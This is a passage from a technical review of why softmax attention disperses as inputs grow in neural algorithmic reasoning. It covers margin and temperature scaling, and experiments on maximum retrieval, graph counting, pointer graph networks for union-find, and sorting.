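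Veličković and colleagues show that a Transformer whose inputs come from a fixed vocabulary can't avoid this blurring by producing more extreme scores on larger inputs. (A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alternates attention with small networks that process each item separately.) A finite vocabulary fits inside a closed and bounded region. The small networks are continuous functions, so they map that region to another closed and bounded region. Attention only averages vectors, so it can't produce anything more extreme than what it averages. None of this depends on the number of items, so the same limits on the scores hold at every size. The argument also works for real numbers in a fixed range. But it assumes a fixed number of layers, and a neural executor runs more steps on larger inputs, so its scores could in principle spread further apart.

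In practice, the ceiling can be low for some attention heads, the separate attention units within a layer, and too high to matter for others. Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread $M - m$ in each head. The average spread was 5.69, which limits any single weight to about 7% among 4,000 tokens. The largest was 14.78, and at that spread the ceiling doesn't drop below 100% until the input reaches about 2.6 million tokens.

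Blurred attention can cause errors because the network passes on only a weighted average of the items' vectors. Suppose the network must find the maximum of a list with one copy of item $a$ and $n - 1$ copies of a smaller item $b$. The attention head outputs $\alpha f(a) + (1-\alpha) f(b)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on $a$ and $f(x)$ is the vector for item $x$. Once $\alpha$ is smaller than the computer's rounding error, this output is identical to the output for a list containing only $b$, so the network must get one of the two lists wrong. This happens even if $a$ has by far the largest weight of any single item.

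Blur in one layer can also cause blur in the next. Fully dispersed attention gives every item the same average, and if the network passes on only that average, all the scores in the next layer are equal. Most networks pass each item's own vector forward too, which keeps the scores from all becoming equal.

### How far ahead the right item must be

Suppose that the right item outscores all the others by a margin $\delta$, that the others tie, and that $T = 1$. Its weight is

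$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\delta}}$$

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, derive the same expression as the lowest weight the right item can have when every other item trails by at least $\delta$. To keep the weight at 0.9, the term $(n-1)e^{-\delta}$ must equal 1/9, so the margin must be

$$\delta = \ln\big(9(n-1)\big)$$

| Items | Weight with a margin of 5 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
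|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 6.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 16,384 | 0.009 | 11.9 |

A margin of 5 looks ample with 16 items, but with 1,024 it leaves the right item with an eighth of the weight. The margin needed to keep that weight constant grows slowly, by about 0.69 each time the number of items doubles. If the scores don't change, lowering the temperature in proportion to $1/\log n$ has the same effect as widening the margin. Several methods therefore multiply the scores by a multiple of $\log n$. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests one of these methods among other remedies, and cites dispersion as the cause of failures to find the right document among a million tokens of text.

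The $\log n$ law depends on the rivals staying a fixed distance behind. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives it for a model in which the gaps between the top scores don't shrink as the input grows. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, give a rule for any set of scores. Let $N(t)$ be the number of items within $t$ of the top score, counting the top item itself. The sharpness $1/T$ at which attention changes from spread out to concentrated grows in step with

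$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

If all the rivals trail by the same gap $\Delta$, this is $\ln n/\Delta$, which is the $\log n$ law again. But if the task is to pick the largest of $n$ numbers spaced evenly between 0 and 1, with scores proportional to the numbers, then a larger $n$ means both more rivals and closer ones, and $\Lambda$ grows in proportion to $n$. For the largest number to get 0.9 of the weight at $T = 1$, the scores must span about $2.3(n-1)$, which is about 35 for 16 numbers and over 2,300 for 1,024.

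Trained language models don't consistently follow the $\log n$ law either. Hayase and Karakida tried different powers of $\log n$ in Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length, and the model predicted text best with powers between 2 and 2.5. When they let a smaller model learn its own sharpness at each length, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted best.

Sharper attention is also harmful when the wrong item has the large margin. Naim and colleagues trained small Transformers to classify whether every number in a list was positive, using numbers mostly between −3 and 3. When a test list contained the number 70, nearly all the attention went to it, and the model classified the list as all positive.

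### The maximum-retrieval experiment

To test dispersion on a simple task, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. Small networks encoded the items, the head averaged the encodings, and another small network predicted the class from the average. The training sets had 5 to 16 items, and the loss covered only the predicted class, so the network had no target for its attention.

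The first row of results in the table gives its accuracy, averaged over ten training runs. Guessing would score 10%.

| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

On sets of 16 items, the attention head put nearly all its weight on the right item. As the sets doubled in size, the weight became more evenly spread across the items.

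The second row shows the effect of a remedy that changes the temperature of the trained network without retraining it. The network first computes its attention weights as usual and measures their entropy, $H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, which is zero when one item has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ items share it equally. If the entropy is above 0.5, the network recomputes the weights at a lower temperature calculated from $H$. For example, an entropy of 2, which corresponds to an even spread over about seven items, gives a temperature of about 0.48, which roughly doubles every gap between scores.

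Veličković and colleagues avoided setting the temperature to zero because the resulting hard attention would ignore the right item whenever another item scored higher. For each case where this happened, they tried temperatures from 0 to 10 and kept the one that gave the right item the most weight. They then fitted the formula's curve to these temperatures, and never let it raise the temperature above 1.

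The gains are statistically significant from 64 items upwards but small, with a maximum of 3.9 percentage points at 1,024 items. With the published coefficients, the formula multiplies the scores by at most about 2.4, while the margin law requires a factor that keeps growing. The lemma therefore still applies, but with a wider spread of scores. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say that their theory still applies to it.

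They also tested adaptive temperature on CLRS-Text, which presents the thirty CLRS algorithms as text. Changing the temperature only at test time didn't work in Gemma 2B, partly because a single number can take up several tokens, so attention shouldn't always focus on one token. Fine-tuning the model with adaptive temperature in place beat ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all the algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, which produce very long texts.

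Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, have since done much better at maximum retrieval by replacing softmax with entmax, a family of functions that can give an item a weight of exactly zero. In one member of the family, an item with score $s_i$ gets weight $\max(0, s_i - \tau)$, with the threshold $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to one. An item whose score is at least 1 higher than every other then gets all the weight, however many others there are.

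Their best version also learns how to rescale its scores with the input's length. According to figures collected in Mohsenvand (2026), *Attention at Absolute Zero*, its accuracy on sets of 4,096 items is 62.7%, the best published before that paper. Exact zeros can't fully solve the problem of close rivals, because if the scores are proportional to evenly spaced priorities, they must span a range of $n - 1$ for the top score to lead the next by 1.

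### Measuring dispersion on its own

Accuracy on maximum retrieval could fall because the attention is too blurred or because the scores are wrong. Mohsenvand separated these two causes, starting with a task based on the card game SET, where the scores could be made exactly right by hand. Each card has several attributes, such as colour and shape, and three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Given one card in hand, the network's attention has to pick out a pair of cards on the table that completes a set. The number of pairs grows from 28 on a table of 8 cards to about 66,000 on a table of 364.

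With the scores set by hand, a completing pair always scored 1.5 higher than the nearest miss. A temperature tuned for 8 cards produced errors from 48 cards upwards, and one tuned for 32 cards produced errors from 256. When Mohsenvand lowered the temperature by the $\log n$ law, attention produced no errors in 1,200 deals at each size, up to 364 cards.

Trained networks behaved similarly. Six networks trained on tables of 8 cards averaged 72.0% accuracy at 364 cards. Multiplying their scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and reading only the best-scoring pairs gave 99.8%. The networks' weights stayed the same throughout, so they had already learned nearly perfect scores and lost accuracy only when softmax averaged over too many pairs.

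Dispersion does not explain every decline in performance as inputs grow. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), small models compared the current letter with the one $N$ places back, and did worse as $N$ grew. The margin for the right position rose from 4.5 at $N = 1$ to 6.7 at $N = 5$ before dropping to 3.6 at $N = 6$, whereas dispersion should have shrunk it steadily. Across 300 models, the margin had almost no correlation with performance. Sharpening the trained attention made the results worse, because the models were also using the weight on the other positions to compute their answers.

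### Scores that are slightly wrong

Mohsenvand next retrained the softmax network from the maximum-retrieval experiment and looked at its learned scores. Within each class, the score rose with priority, as it should. But each class had its own small offset, so two items with the same priority but different classes could get different scores. Across 20 trained networks, these offsets amounted to between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the priority range.

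Suppose the network scores class A items as if their priority were 0.003 higher. A class A item with priority 0.997 then outscores a class B item with priority 0.999. In a set of 16, the top two priorities are on average about 0.059 apart, so the bonus rarely matters. In a set of 4,096, the average gap is about 0.00025, and about a dozen items lie within 0.003 of the top, so the network often picks an item because of its class.

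Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution. Changing the temperature can't fix it, because the temperature doesn't affect the order of the scores. On sets of 4,096 items, the retrained networks were right 17.6% of the time with ordinary softmax and 36.3% with hard attention, which reads only the item with the top score. A simulation that used only the class offsets predicted the hard-attention accuracy to within half a percentage point on average, which is strong evidence that the offsets caused the failure.

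These networks were weaker than the original ones, by up to 18.5 percentage points at some sizes, so the 36.3% may not apply exactly to the originals. A second group, retrained with a smaller penalty on large weights, came closer to the published results and scored 32.5% with hard attention.

Another of Mohsenvand's networks compares priorities directly and gives each item a soft count of the other items that beat it. Although its comparisons were right, it scored 42% at 4,096 items with the soft counts. With the same trained weights, it scored at least 99.96% when it used exact yes-or-no comparisons.

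### Errors that build up from step to step

A looped network has a further problem, because each step starts from the previous step's output. Mohsenvand measured this on depth-first search, using a looped network that carries real-valued vectors from step to step, trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of 64. For each node, the margin is the score of its true parent in the search tree minus the highest score of any other candidate.

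At depths like those in training, the margin was about 15. Deeper in the tree it fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, depending on the training run. A negative margin means the network picks the wrong parent. Overall, the network found 96.6%, 76.0% and 87.6% of the parents in the three runs. A margin of 15 is far more than softmax needs to concentrate on one of 64 candidates, so dispersion in the final choice doesn't explain these errors.

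A second version rebuilds its state at every step from the input and a set of yes-or-no values. It found every parent, and its margin fell only slightly, from 10.0 near the root to 9.1 at depth 63. This suggests that the carried numbers cause the errors, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the second version also replaces real-valued results with yes-or-no ones.

Running a trained network for more steps can make its errors worse, whereas Bellman-Ford itself never loses a correct answer by continuing. Mohsenvand tested networks trained on Bellman-Ford on finding shortest paths across a map of 250 towns, starting from a town at one end, with the farthest town 63 roads away. The three networks that carried real-valued vectors peaked at 53.6%, 62.0% and 89.2% accuracy after 2, 3 and 19 steps, then fell to 23.2%, 10.8% and 54.0% by step 80.

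### Would attention targets on small inputs help?

None of these maximum-retrieval or looped networks was trained with attention targets, so the measurements don't show whether such targets would have prevented the failures. We can make some predictions from how the losses work, but experiments would have to confirm them.

Attention targets should delay dispersion, because the usual loss on attention weights keeps raising the right item's margin even after the network's answers are right. A loss on the final answer raises it less, because later layers can learn to recover the answer from a blend of items. By the margin law, the right item needs a margin of 9.1 to have a weight of 0.9 among 1,024 items, so training on 16 items would have to bring its weight to about 0.998. For 16,384 items, the weight among 16 would have to be about 0.9999. Each tenfold reduction in the attention loss on small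 inputs allows inputs roughly ten times as large.

But the gradient on the scores is proportional to the gap between the current attention weight and its target, so it shrinks as the gap closes, and any penalty on large model weights works against it. However small the loss becomes, a fixed margin will eventually be too small as inputs grow. If the competing items also get closer together in larger inputs, the requirement is much harder to meet than these figures suggest.

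Attention targets could also reduce the offsets behind the resolution failure, but only where the training sets include items with close top priorities. With random priorities and 5 to 16 items, the top two are within 0.003 of each other in about 3% of sets, or roughly 400,000 of the 12.8 million seen in training, so Mohsenvand's claim that sets of 16 never require such fine distinctions is slightly too strong. An attention target would identify the right item even when both belong to the same class, which a class target can't do. To work on 4,096 items, though, the network must separate priorities 0.00025 apart, and the top two are that close in only about one training set in 400. Adding more of these close cases to the training data might therefore help more than adding attention targets, and a network that compares the priorities directly would avoid the problem.

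Supervising attention is less likely to help with errors that build up over steps. It can widen the margin at the depths seen in training, so that accumulated errors take longer to erase it. But a run on a 16-node graph has no step 50 to supervise, and choosing the right item doesn't guarantee that the numbers read from it are accurate. Teacher forcing may even hide the problem during training, because it replaces those numbers with the true ones.

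Supervised intermediate states can help more directly if the network carries only those states from step to step, as in ForgetNet. ForgetNet's large gain on depth-first search fits this explanation. A network with discrete states could also round away small errors at every step, provided that it still chooses the right state.

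## What happens when the network is told where to attend?

Attention targets can greatly improve accuracy on larger inputs, but only if the network can compute the right attention and use it well. Most of the evidence comes from three sets of experiments published between 2018 and 2020. The networks counted parts of a graph, followed chains of lookups, or tracked which nodes were connected as a graph changed.

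### Counting green nodes

Knyazev and colleagues began with a task in which the edges of the graph don't matter. Every node is red, green or blue, and the network has to count the green ones. They trained the network on 500 graphs of 4 to 25 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 200. A harder test set added six new colours, made from red, blue and a fourth channel for transparency. None contains green, so they shouldn't affect the count.

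Attention in these networks gives each node in the graph a single weight. The network multiplies each node's vector by that weight, drops every node whose weight is below a threshold, and uses the remaining nodes to count. In the supervised version, the training loss also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's weights and the target weights.

In a 20-node graph with four green nodes, each green node has a target of 1/4. A network that attends equally to all 20 nodes has a divergence of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. The divergence is zero only when each green node has a quarter of the attention.

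The table gives the percentage of graphs on which each of two kinds of GNN counted correctly. GIN adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, while ChebyNet averages them and keeps the average separate from the node's own vector.

| Network | Training sizes | Larger graphs | Larger graphs with new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, no attention | 96 | 71 | 26 |
| GIN, attention without targets | 94 | 13 | 11 |
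| GIN, attention with targets | 100 | 96 | 89 |
| ChebyNet, no attention | 100 | 93 | 15 |
| ChebyNet, attention without targets | 80 | 16 | 11 |
| ChebyNet, attention with targets | 100 | 94 | 75 |

With new colours, the best network without attention scored 26%. Supervised attention raised this to 89%, although the result varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 18 points). Attention without targets was worse than no attention on both sets of larger graphs.

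The 63-point gain came mainly from supervision teaching ChebyNet to ignore nodes unlike any it had seen. Graph size explains little of the gain, because ChebyNet without attention already scored 93% on larger graphs with familiar colours, and attention targets added only one point.

The training data can explain why the unsupervised networks struggled with new colours. Every training node is purely red, green or blue, so a network can count the green nodes directly or subtract the red and blue ones from the total. Both rules fit the training data. But if a new node contains both red and blue, the second rule subtracts it twice and the count is one too low. A network that drops every node that isn't green before counting avoids this problem.

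### Keeping a fixed share of the nodes

Correct attention didn't help much when the network used it badly. Knyazev and colleagues also tested top-k pooling, an older method that keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead of all those above a threshold. With top-k pooling and attention targets, GIN scored 39% on larger graphs and ChebyNet scored 86%. With new colours, they scored only 28% and 31%, even though both networks ranked green nodes above the others almost perfectly.

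Keeping a fixed share of the nodes can't suit both small and large graphs. No graph has more than ten green nodes, but a 25-node graph may have all ten, so the network must keep at least 40% of the nodes to include them. In a 200-node graph, 40% is 80 nodes, and at least 70 of those are not green.

A threshold also removes some of the dispersion that softmax produces. Suppose a 200-node graph has ten green nodes, each scoring 3 higher than each of the 190 others. Softmax gives each green node about 5.1% of the attention and each of the others about 0.26%. Together, the others hold almost half the attention, but a threshold of 5%, which Knyazev and colleagues used in one supervised network, removes them all.

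However, the fixed threshold also fails when the graph is large enough. In a graph of 2,000 nodes with the same ten green ones, each green node's weight falls to 0.9%, which is below the threshold, so the network would drop every node.

### Why small attention errors cost so much

To measure the quality of attention, Knyazev and colleagues calculated how often a node that matters gets a higher weight than one that doesn't. This is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Counting accuracy rose exponentially with the AUC and came close to 100% only when attention was almost perfect. Even at an AUC of 99%, it was significantly lower.

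One misplaced node can make the network miscount while barely lowering the AUC. A 200-node graph with ten green nodes has 1,900 pairs of a green node and a node of another colour. If one blue node outranks all ten green ones, only ten of those pairs are wrong, so the AUC is still 99.5%. But any threshold that keeps the green nodes also keeps the blue one, and the network may count 11. In a 25-node graph with ten green nodes, the same mistake would lower the AUC to 93.3%. A high AUC is therefore less reassuring on a large graph, which also has more nodes that could be misplaced.

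### Counting triangles

In the second task, the network had to count the triangles in a graph, where a triangle is three nodes that are all connected to each other. Knyazev and colleagues trained on 30,000 graphs of 4 to 25 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 100 nodes. A node's own features don't determine how many triangles it belongs to, so a separate GNN computed the attention. The stronger of the two networks in the table, ChebyGIN, combines elements of ChebyNet and GIN.

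| Attention | GIN, training sizes | GIN, larger graphs | ChebyGIN, training sizes | ChebyGIN, larger graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 22 | 66 | 30 |
| Without targets | 47 | 20 | 67 | 26 |
| With targets | 49 | 22 | 88 | 48 |
| True weights supplied | 94 | 85 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

Training with attention targets raised ChebyGIN's accuracy on larger graphs from 30% to 48%, but made no difference to GIN's. Attention AUC was 96% for ChebyGIN and 76% for GIN, so GIN had not learned to attend correctly even though it had a target for every node.

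Supplying the true weights spares the network most of the task, because the attention network must otherwise count the triangles that contain each node. The weights can even reveal the answer. Each triangle has three nodes, so a node in exactly one triangle has a weight of $1/(3T)$, where $T$ is the total number of triangles. The gap between 48% and 99.4% therefore reflects how hard it is to compute the right attention on larger graphs, a difficulty that training with target weights doesn't remove.

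### Why unsupervised attention gets stuck

Networks with unsupervised attention often did well on graphs of the training size. One GIN with top-k pooling scored 99.6% on these graphs but only 17% on larger ones. Its attention ranked nodes poorly, with an average AUC of 75%, but this hardly affected its score on small graphs, so the loss on the answer did little to improve the attention.

Poor attention also weakens the training signal that could correct it. Let $f(x_i)$ be the vector that the network computes for node $i$, using parameters $w$. The network passes on $\alpha_i f(x_i)$, so the gradient for those parameters is

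$$\frac{\partial\,(\alpha_i f(x_i))}{\partial w} = \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w}$$

If a red node starts with an attention weight of 0.3 and a green one with 0.01, the red node initially has 30 times as much influence on what the network learns. The network adapts to the red nodes, which makes the existing attention more useful and harder to change. Knyazev and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the network needs good attention to learn about the graph but can't attend well until it has done so.

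In the colour task, a single vector determines the attention scores, and its best direction is the one that responds only to green. Knyazev and colleagues counted a starting vector as good if its cosine similarity with that direction was above 0.5. A random vector qualifies 25% of the time with three input features, but only about 2% of the time with 16. In their experiments, unsupervised networks that started with a bad vector never recovered, even with longer training.

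Supervised networks did recover on this task, although a bad start slowed them down. The loss on the attention weights acts directly on the scores, so it works even when the rest of the network has adapted to the wrong nodes. Attention targets therefore help partly by making training more reliable, which can matter at any graph size.

### Making targets by removing nodes

For many tasks, nobody knows what the correct attention weights are. Knyazev and colleagues therefore developed a form of weak supervision that estimates them using a second network without attention. They train this network on the task first, then remove each node in turn and measure how much its prediction changes. If $y$ is the prediction for the whole graph and $y_i$ the prediction without node $i$, the node's target weight is

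$$\alpha_i^{target} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

Suppose four nodes a, b, c and d form two triangles, a–b–c and b–c–d. Removing a or d destroys one triangle, while removing b or c destroys both. If the second network counts perfectly, removing a, b, c or d changes its count by 1, 2, 2 or 1 respectively, and the target weights are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. These are the weights that the triangle task defines. The method also gives the exact weights for counting green nodes, since removing a green node changes the count by one and removing any other node doesn't change it.

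ChebyNet with these estimated targets scored 90% on larger colour graphs and 73% with new colours, close to the 94% and 75% it reached with the true targets. On larger triangle graphs, though, ChebyGIN scored 30%, no better than without attention. The network that supplied the targets was probably too weak, because ChebyGIN without attention counted correctly in only 66% of graphs of the training size. Removing a node also changes how many edges its neighbours have, and the network uses those edge counts as input, so some of the change in the prediction may have nothing to do with triangles.

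The researchers also tried weak supervision on protein graphs, where the true attention weights are unknown. They trained networks to recognise enzymes on graphs of up to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 201 to 5,748 nodes. Accuracy was 29.7% without attention, 51.9% with unsupervised attention and 54.3% with weak supervision. The 2.4-point gain from weak supervision over unsupervised attention is small compared with the variation between runs, as the standard deviations were about five points.

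### Following longer chains

Attention targets often come with targets for intermediate results, which makes it hard to tell which kind helped. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by giving the intermediate results to both of the networks it compares. The task uses tables that each turn one three-bit string into another. Given the input "001 t2 t1", the network should look up 001 in table t2, then look up the result in t1. The correct output lists the starting string and the result of each lookup, for example 001, 000, 011.

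Both were recurrent networks with attention, but the guided version was trained with an extra loss that gave it an attention target for each output, first the first input item, then the second, then the third. The unguided networks learned the training examples almost perfectly but never averaged more than 30% on the held-out ones. The guided networks were nearly perfect on inputs and pairs of tables that were absent from training, and slightly less accurate with tables that had appeared only alone in training.

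All those tests used chains of two tables, the same length as in training. On longer chains, the guided networks' attention spread out and their accuracy dropped rapidly. Networks that received the correct attention weights instead of computing them were almost always perfect, even on very long chains. The lookups therefore worked at every length tested, and the guided networks failed because they had difficulty finding the right item to read. This fits the prediction that attention targets on small inputs delay dispersion without preventing it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the attention scores had become too close together or had become highest for the wrong items.

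Hupkes and colleagues found no similar improvement when they forced unguided networks to concentrate their attention on a few items, so sharper attention was not enough by itself. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) later found that guided networks had a more modular structure, with small groups of neurons responsible for specific functions.

### Supervising pointers for union-find

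In *Pointer Graph Networks*, the network uses its supervised attention to choose a single node, so the attention can't spread over several nodes. Veličković and colleagues trained it to imitate data structures that track which nodes in a graph are connected. The simpler of these is union-find. The graph starts without edges, and each operation checks whether two nodes are connected and connects them if they aren't.

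Union-find gives every node one pointer. Following the pointers from any node leads to the root of its group, which points to itself, and two nodes are connected if they have the same root. Each node has a random priority, and when two groups merge, the root with the lower priority points to the other. Whenever the algorithm follows a path to a root, it redirects every node on that path to point directly at the root, which makes later searches shorter.

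Take five nodes with priorities a 0.9, b 0.4, c 0.7, d 0.2 and e 0.5. At first, each node points to itself.

| Operation | Already connected? | Pointer that changes | Nodes on the paths to the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | No | b now points to a | a, b |
| c, d | No | d now points to c | c, d |
| b, d | No | c now points to a | a, b, c, d |
| d, a | Yes | d now points to a | a, c, d |

For each operation, the network's input gives every node's priority and marks the two nodes in question. The network passes messages along the current pointers and computes attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ between all pairs of nodes. It also predicts a yes-or-no mask value $\mu_i$ for each node, which determines whether its pointer can change:

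$$\pi_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases}\pi_i^{(t-1)} & \text{if } \mu_i = 1\\[2pt] \arg\max_j \alpha_{ij}^{(t)} & \text{if } \mu_i = 0\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the node that $i$ points to. In the next round, messages can travel along the pointers in both directions.

The network is trained with three losses, on its pointers, its masks and its answer to the connection question. In the last operation of the example, the pointer loss trains d to put all its attention on a. The mask loss trains the mask to be 0 for a, c and d, which are on the two paths, and 1 for b and e.

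Training uses teacher forcing for both the pointers and the masks. At test time, the network points to whichever node has the highest attention weight, so the right node needs only a slightly higher weight than each of the others, however many there are. The network can still choose the wrong node.

### Results on 20, 50 and 100 nodes

The second data structure, the link/cut tree, also supports removing edges. Each operation joins two nodes if they aren't connected, or cuts an edge between them if they are. The tree of pointers can differ greatly from the graph it represents, and one operation can rearrange many pointers, so a link/cut tree is much harder to imitate than union-find.

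Veličković and colleagues trained on 70 sequences of 30 operations with 20 nodes, and tested on sequences of 75 operations with 50 nodes and 150 operations with 100 nodes. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five training runs. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for perfect answers. The plain GNN passes messages between all pairs of nodes and is trained with a loss only on its answers.

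| Network | Union-find, 20 | 50 | 100 | Link/cut tree, 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 0.892 | 0.851 | 0.733 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.401 |
| Supervised pointers, no masks | 0.910 | 0.628 | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.367 | 0.353 |
| Full Pointer Graph Network | 0.895 | 0.887 | 0.866 | 0.651 | 0.624 | 0.616 |
| True pointers supplied | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.776 | 0.744 | 0.636 |

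On union-find, the full network's score fell by only 0.029 between 20 and 100 nodes, while the plain GNN's fell by 0.159. On link/cut trees, the full network was better at every size but far from perfect even at the size it was trained on. This kind of network still has trouble with much larger graphs. A Pointer Graph Network that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used as a baseline did not find the complete set of shortest paths correctly on any 1,600-node graph.

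Supervising the pointers without masks gave the highest score of the three learned versions on 20-node union-find, but at 100 nodes it made the network worse than the plain GNN (0.499 against 0.733). Without masks, the share of correct pointers fell from 80.3% at 20 nodes to 20.3% at 100, compared with a fall from 76.9% to 55.0% with masks.

Without a mask, the network chooses every pointer again after each operation. Over 150 operations on 100 nodes, it makes 15,000 choices, each among 100 candidates. Most of the pointers should stay the same, but at any step the network can replace a correct one with a wrong one. With a mask, it copies most pointers exactly and makes new choices only where it predicts they are needed. The copied pointers are discrete, so they don't drift as real-valued vectors can.

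The masks were 95.0% accurate at 20 nodes and 97.3% at 100, but the network may not have predicted them better on larger graphs. If an operation involves four nodes out of 100, a mask that leaves every pointer unchanged is already 96% accurate.

### How pointers that are often wrong can still help

At 100 nodes, only 55% of the full network's union-find pointers matched the true ones, yet its F1 score was 0.866. The pointers don't have to match exactly, because many arrangements represent the same groups. In the five-node example, d points to c after the third operation and to a after the fourth. Both arrangements lead from d to the root a, so they give the same answers.

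Veličković and colleagues found a clear case of this when they connected nodes one by one in order of priority. The true algorithm produced a single long chain, but the network's pointers formed a tree half as deep that still represented the correct groups at every step. A shallow tree suits a GNN better because information travels only one edge per round of messages.

They suggest that the loss on the answers moves the pointers towards such shallower trees. This is plausible, but the effect would have to be indirect, because no gradient passes through the choice of the highest attention weight and the network uses the true pointers throughout training. The answer loss can therefore change the pointers only through the node vectors that both predictions share. Some of the differences may be harmless mistakes.

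The two-way edges also reduce the effect of mistakes. If d points to c, messages can also travel from c to d, so one wrong pointer is less likely to cut a node off from its group. When the researchers allowed messages in only one direction, the F1 score on 100-node link/cut trees fell from 0.616 to 0.561.

To test how much useful information the learned pointers contained, Veličković and colleagues froze them and trained a new GNN to answer the questions using only those pointers. It scored 0.889 on 100-node union-find, slightly more than the original network. On link/cut trees it scored 0.546, below the original network but above the plain GNN.

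The 55% figure may also overstate how faithful the pointers are, because a node that no operation has involved still points to itself, which is easy to get right. If each operation picks two nodes at random, such nodes average about 31% of the total over a run of 150 operations on 100 nodes.

The pointers an algorithm uses are not always the best attention targets for a network. On link/cut trees, a network given the true pointers scored 0.776 at 20 nodes but 0.636 at 100. At 200 nodes it scored 0.619, while the network that chose its own pointers scored 0.636. The true pointers can form long paths, which work well for an algorithm that follows them one by one but badly for a GNN with one round of messages per operation.

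### Separating supervision from architecture

A Pointer Graph Network has both extra training targets and a different way of passing messages. To separate their effects, Veličković and colleagues tested several altered versions on link/cut trees with 100 nodes.

| Version | F1 score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 0.401 | 0.123 |
| GNN with pointer and mask targets it can't act on | 0.541 | 0.059 |
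| Pointers learned only from whether they lead to correct answers | 0.524 | 0.104 |
| Mask targets but no pointer targets | 0.558 | 0.022 |
| Full Pointer Graph Network | 0.616 | 0.009 |

The network in the second row is trained to predict pointers and masks but still passes messages between all pairs of nodes, so its predictions don't affect where it reads. It scored 0.140 higher than the plain GNN. Using the predicted pointers and masks added another 0.075. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from the extra targets alone, presumably because learning to predict pointers improved the node vectors. This proportion is only a rough estimate because the plain GNN's scores varied so much between runs.

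The mask seems to matter more than the pointer targets. The score fell by 0.058 without the pointer targets and by 0.263 without the mask, which put it well below the score of the network that couldn't act on its predictions. But removing the mask removes both its training target and the network's ability to keep old pointers, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of mask supervision alone.

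Veličković and colleagues also found that the nodes on the two paths to the roots contributed more to the Pointer Graph Network's answers than to the plain GNN's. On larger union-find problems, the plain GNN hardly distinguished the other nodes on those paths from the rest of the graph.

### Recent work supervises states instead

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to put a loss directly on attention in algorithmic tasks. Recent work more often supervises the algorithm's states, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos do for insertion sort, or trains on answers alone, as Mohsenvand does. State targets don't always suffice on larger inputs. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained Transformers with state targets on eight CLRS algorithms, but in a pilot with one training run per version, no version got more than 0.3% of 64-node problems entirely right.

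Researchers can also guide attention without giving it targets. For arithmetic, *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023) adds biases to the attention scores, including a sliding window that limits each position to nearby digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a Transformer learned to attend to the correct pairs of digits as a by-product of an auxiliary loss, although this was not a test on longer numbers.

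Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use hard attention and train with targets for the states, but deliberately give no targets for the choice of neighbour. Each node's state comes from a small fixed set, and reading from the wrong neighbour will often produce the wrong next state. The loss on the states can therefore also train the network to choose the right neighbour.

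## How did a network trained on lists of 8 numbers sort lists of 100?

Yan and colleagues trained a Neural Execution Engine, the masked sorting network from the first section, on lists of at most 8 numbers. It then sorted lists of 100 without error. The training included targets for the mask, but these seem to help only if the network can also compute and use a mask at test time.

### Where a plain transformer failed

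Yan and colleagues first trained an ordinary transformer on selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the end of a sorted list. The training lists held up to 8 whole numbers between 0 and 255. At every step, the transformer received the algorithm's intermediate state (the unsorted list and the part sorted so far) and was trained to predict the next number.

The transformer placed about 93% of the numbers correctly in lists of 8, but fewer than 10% in lists of 100. Most of the mistakes involved numbers close in value. For example, given 132, 126, 131, 129, 127, 130, 128 and 125, it left out 131. Changes to the architecture raised its accuracy on lists of 8 to 99%, but it still fell steeply on longer lists.

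Yan and colleagues then plotted the transformer's attention weights as it sorted 100 numbers. For the first few outputs, attention was concentrated on the right number. After about the eighth output it became less concentrated, and the transformer often repeated the same number. Dispersion over more items can't be the whole cause, because all 100 numbers were there from the start, when attention was still concentrated. The transformer had also never produced a ninth output in training.

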